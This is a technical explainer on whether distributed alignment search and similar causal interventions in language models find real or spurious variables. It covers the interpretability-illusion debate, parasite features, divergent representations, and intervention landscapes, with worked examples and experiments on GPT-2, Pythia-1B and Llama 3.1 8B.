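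They expect the illusion in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. Such an MLP receives the variable as part of its input, so some disconnected direction in its activations will usually correlate with the variable. The MLP can also write to the direction that the later component reads. They recommend searching the main hidden state instead, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a given token goes through it.

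### The reply from the authors of DAS

In their reply, Wu and colleagues dispute both the test and the evidence. They apply the test to a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues used as an illustration. The network turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. With base 1 and source 5, swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the 45-degree line between the first two neurons gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues regard the first swap as faithful and the second as illusory.

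The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap using only the remainder gives an output of 1.8, or 20% of the effect. They argue that even the faithful direction counts as an illusion by this test.

That figure depends on using the remainder at its original length, which is less than 1. Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the line that the remainder spans, which requires a unit vector. With a unit vector, the third neuron's direction and the illusory direction both keep their entire effect, because this network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both remainders point along it. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part of the MLP has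 many dimensions.

Wu and colleagues' broader point doesn't depend on this calculation. Hidden states vary in many directions, including some that have no effect on later layers, and a faithful direction need not be perpendicular to those. Some overlap with the disconnected part is therefore normal and doesn't by itself show that an alignment is spurious.

They object to the GPT-2 evidence because the swap in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, while the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They read this as a failure to find any structure. A fall in log odds can also look large when the probabilities have barely changed. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the log odds fall by half. But GPT-2's preference for the right name was much stronger than that, at about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% fall in log odds would bring it down to between 6 and 7 to 1, which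 is a substantial effect for one block but not a successful alignment.

In their second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in GPT-2 XL to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", using a sentence about the Colosseum as the source. This worked in many layers, but the effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or copied the whole MLP activation from the source. However, they trained a new direction for each pair of facts and scored it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction can overfit, and that the algorithm it supports is only "return the source's answer".

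The two sides later disagreed less. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) adds that the effect seems "strongest when overfitting to a small dataset". Its co-authors include Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the original DAS paper and the reply. Overfitting is a good explanation for the single-pair facts, but a weaker one for the name experiment, because the direction learned there also worked on new names and templates.

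### Parasite features

The interpretability illusion relies on a direction that can't affect the output. Sutter and colleagues drop this requirement in *Parasite Features*. A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs for which a variable is true from those for which it is false. Moving the hidden state along a *steering direction* changes the output predictably. A *parasite feature* is an alignment that joins a discriminative direction to a steering direction that the network doesn't connect to it.

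The network may use both directions for other purposes. A model needs gender to choose between "he" and "she" and grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are". Neither direction is disconnected, so a test that removes the disconnected part could miss a parasite feature that links them.

#### The theorem

In exact form, the three assumptions of the theorem for linear maps are:

1. **Steering.** There is a unit vector S and a threshold t > 0. If h · S > t, the network gives the answer that the algorithm gives when the variable is true. If h · S < −t, it gives the answer for false.
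2. **Discrimination.** There is a unit vector D and a threshold δ > 0. Every hidden state has h · D > δ if the variable is true and h · D < −δ if it is false.
3. **Separation.** D and S aren't parallel, and

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{m+t}{2\delta}$$

Here m is the largest size of h · S among the natural states, and the gap is the smallest distance between t and the size of h · S. The spread is the largest difference along D between two states with the same value of the variable.

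The proof constructs an invertible matrix for which a swap moves the state along S by c times the difference between source and base along D, where we can choose c freely. If the two inputs have different values, the move must carry even the farthest state past the threshold. The difference along D then exceeds 2δ, so any c above (m + t)/2δ is enough. If the inputs have the same value, the move must be smaller than the gap. The difference is then at most the spread, so c must be below gap/spread. The inequality comes from these two bounds, and the third assumption guarantees that some c satisfies both.

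The theorem holds even if D and S are perpendicular. But for inputs with the same value, the proof only shows that the swap doesn't change the network's answer, so the swap passes only if that answer was already right. The conclusion that every swap passes therefore applies to tasks the network solves, such as addition, and not to the gender rule.

Because a rotation can't amplify a small difference, the version for rotations replaces the third assumption with two stricter ones. The first is δ > m + t, which means that the discriminative direction must separate the two groups by more than the steering direction needs. The second is that the spread along D plus the spread along S must be less than twice the gap. In the worked example, m is 1 and t can be as small as we like, so the theorem covers a = ±2 but not a = ±0.5. (The printed proof swaps along the difference D − S, which pushes the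 output the wrong way. With D + S, the argument goes through.)

#### One dimension with a flexible map

Sutter and colleagues compared two kinds of one-dimensional swap. One uses the usual rotation. The other, which they call "rotation+linear", rotates the whole state, applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates, and swaps the first of the resulting coordinates.

For a one-dimensional swap, the second map is as expressive as any invertible matrix, although they describe it as only minimally more expressive than a rotation. Such a swap depends only on the vector it measures along and the vector it pushes along, and two vectors always lie in some plane. The second map therefore has twice as many free parameters as the rotation.

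#### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B

The first task turns the worked example into an experiment. The base might begin "The man next to the counter" and the source "The woman next to the counter". The absurd algorithm predicts a singular verb after the first and a plural verb after the second. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, correctly assigns higher probability to singular verbs after both.

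Sutter and colleagues trained swaps on the last token of the subject, using 400 pairs, and tested them on 50 others. For pairs with the same gender, they trained the swap to leave the output unchanged, even though the algorithm calls for a plural verb when both subjects are feminine. The rotation+linear map strongly affected the verb's number in many layers, most of all in layer 4. Plain rotations had a weaker but not negligible effect.

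The advantage of the more flexible rotation+linear maps over rotations varied between models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, rotations typically multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 8, and rotation+linear maps by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were about 13 for rotations and 12 for rotation+linear maps. At least in that model, a one-dimensional rotation made gender control the verb as strongly as the more flexible map did. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium had also found parasites.

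These swaps all acted on the main hidden state, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to search. Searching there protects against spurious alignments that rely on an MLP the network bypasses, but not against those that rely on two unrelated directions within the main hidden state.

#### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

Nobody would believe the gender algorithm, so a high score for it does little harm. The second task uses the carry variable from *MIB* and is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, the algorithm predicts 81.

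Sutter and colleagues trained on 34,400 pairs at the last token and tested on 1,000 new ones. Rotations couldn't align the carry consistently, but the rotation+linear map succeeded, with its best result in layer 20. *MIB*'s rotations had also failed to find the carry in this model, even though they swapped 16 dimensions. At width 4,096, the successful one-dimensional rotation+linear map has 8,190 free parameters, compared with 65,280 for a 16-dimensional rotation, though the two studies may have differed in other ways.

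They then required the swap to add or subtract some other number n, from 1 to 9, instead of 10 when the carry changed. No sensible algorithm for addition would change 91 to 84 (with n = 7) because a carry had disappeared. Yet the map reached an accuracy of at least 96.6% for every n from 1 to 10. This test is similar to training a search on arbitrary labels. The high accuracy for 10 is therefore hardly evidence for the carry, although the test doesn't prove that the result is spurious.

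A third task shows that parasite features can carry over to new words. In sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", the adjectives should determine the sentiment. Sutter and colleagues trained a swap in layer 22 that made the topic determine it instead, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives that weren't in the training data, the swap typically multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37. Testing on new words didn't expose the parasite because the model does distinguish entertainment from food.

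### Maps of the output and ablation

To diagnose these alignments, Sutter and colleagues plotted an *intervention landscape* over the two coordinates that the 2 × 2 matrix acts on. For each point in this plane, they took a random test input, moved its hidden state to that point, and recorded how the output changed.

In the gender and carry tasks, the natural states formed two separate groups along one diagonal, in a region where the output didn't change. The regions that changed the output lay on either side, along the other diagonal. In the carry task, the region on one side added 10 to the output and the region on the other subtracted 10. Moving a state from one natural group to the other didn't change the output, so the swap had to push states into the regions that did.

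For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement. In layer 2, the best layer, singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively. Moving the state from one group to the other also moved it between the output regions, as we'd expect if the model uses the variable.

The position of the natural states is better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals, because the 2 × 2 matrix can stretch the plane, which changes the angles but not which points lie in which region. The landscape also covers only the plane that the search selected, so it would miss the carry if the model stores it elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

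*Ablation* tests whether the model depends on the subspace. Sutter and colleagues deleted the plane they had found for the carry by projecting the hidden state onto the directions perpendicular to it. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting ten random planes gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a reported variation of 0.13 points.

The drop is somewhat larger than random planes cause, but a model that relied on this plane for every carry should have got many more sums wrong. But models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, and a carry stored in two places could survive the loss of one. A small drop is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence against the alignment, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

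A large drop would be ambiguous too, because a parasite for gender and verb number may include a direction that the model uses for real subject-verb agreement. Deleting the parasite could then damage agreement even if gender plays no part. Ablation is harder to interpret for large subspaces, since deleting half the hidden state could damage almost any task. Sutter and colleagues couldn't run the carry test on their gender task because the model doesn't follow that rule.

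### Distance from natural states

The 45-degree swap gave the state (0, 1), but every natural state in that example has b = −1. Another possible diagnostic is therefore to check whether the swap produces hidden states that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such states divergent and shows that they are hard to avoid. For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre.

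Copying the whole hidden state at one place always gives a natural state there, so divergence is zero at k = d as well as at k = 0. A one-dimensional swap can produce a less natural state than a full copy, so divergence doesn't simply grow with k.

The paper measures divergence with the *Earth Mover's Distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For three common methods, including Boundless DAS, the distance between natural and edited states was larger than the distance between natural states alone. Some divergence is harmless, so this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

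#### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence does not undermine a claim about the output if it has no effect on the later layers. For example, the change may be along a disconnected direction. Or only the sign of a coordinate may matter, so that 3 and 5 have the same effect even if only one of them ever occurs with the base's values for the other coordinates.

Pernicious divergence activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is silent on the relevant natural inputs. The paper gives an example with four coordinates and three neurons, where a positive total from the neurons means "class A". The third neuron outputs

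$$\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

and is zero on every natural state in the example. One state from class B is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two neurons output zero, but the third outputs 0.5, so the network answers "class A" through a neuron that no class A input activates. The edit produced the expected answer without using the network's normal route to it.

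One proposed safeguard is to move the edited state to the nearest weighted average of natural class A states. In the example this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer answers class A, even though this point is halfway between the two class A states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Because an average of natural states may itself be unnatural, this projection can remove a legitimate effect along with a spurious one.

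A hidden pathway can also cause a *dormant behavioural change*, which shows up only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the edited state produces "class A" as long as a context value is below 0.75. Above that, the network outputs "class C", which it never normally does when the context value is below 1. Tests that used only context values below 0.75 would miss the change. Ruling it out completely would require testing every context.

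#### Training swaps to stay natural

Researchers can add the distance to the training objective instead of checking it afterwards. The *counterfactual latent loss* pulls each edited state towards an average of natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce. Adding small amounts of this loss to Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA.

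In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of this loss alone reduced the Earth Mover's Distance along the two relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. The IIA was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for the usual DAS loss. Alignments with less divergence also tended to work better on groups of classes that weren't used in training, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in how well they worked. The networks were small and the task was synthetic, so the relationship may be weaker in language models.

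In the worked example, this loss would pull a masculine base with a feminine source towards (2, −1), the only natural state with a feminine subject. Producing a plural verb would then conflict with keeping the state natural. However, the loss also reduces harmless divergence, and the paper offers no general way to recognise pernicious divergence.

Parasite features are also harder to detect by distance than the original illusion. A dormant direction hardly varies on the data, so moving along it is divergent by definition. But Sutter and colleagues point out that a steering direction may be active in ordinary text. A swap that makes the model predict a plural verb after "the woman" could land near states that the model produces for "the women". The edited state might look natural when compared with all English sentences but not when compared only with sentences about one woman, so the result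 can depend on which inputs are used for comparison.

### When the effect is real but the explanation is wrong

A swap along a spurious direction changes the output, and the network computes everything after the swap with its own weights. Wu and colleagues therefore reject the word "illusion". If further experiments confirmed such effects, they would regard the effects as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure".

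The tiny network that outputs x makes this objection hard to dismiss. After a rotation of its first two coordinates, the same computation becomes x − x + x. The first x lies along the supposedly illusory direction, the −x cancels it, and the third neuron carries the last x. In this description, the swap acts on a real copy of x whose effect another part of the state normally cancels. Wu and colleagues conclude that several correct abstractions can exist for the same network.

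Makelov and colleagues accept that their tiny example allows both descriptions, but they doubt the second one for GPT-2. It would require almost exact cancellation in most of the MLPs between two communicating components, and even in MLPs with random weights. A simpler explanation is that such directions arise from the geometry, whether or not training gave them a role. Moving the boundary between the MLP and the rest of the network could make the direction look faithful again, but only by mixing components that seem to have different functions.

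Makelov and colleagues show that a one-dimensional swap in an MLP corresponds to a rank-one edit, a small change to the MLP's weights that produces the same output at that token. This could explain why researchers can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. An edit that works through a dormant pathway is enough to make the model say "Rome", but it would mislead researchers trying to find where the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower.

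We can test the gender rule with ordinary inputs. Changing "man" to "woman" doesn't make the model prefer a plural verb, so the algorithm is wrong about the model's normal behaviour. The carry is harder to test, because Llama's answers agree with the algorithm when there is no intervention.

Sutter and colleagues call an alignment parasitic only if the two directions are causally independent, but they don't have a complete definition of causal independence. They suggest two conditions, either of which should generally be sufficient. Either the directions concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the output changes along the steering direction. Gender and verb number meet the first condition in English. A carry and a change of ten are related when adding numbers, so the evidence against that alignment comes from the landscape,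 the ablation, and the equally successful swaps for other numbers. Even if the alignment is parasitic, Llama may still compute the carry in a form that these maps didn't capture.
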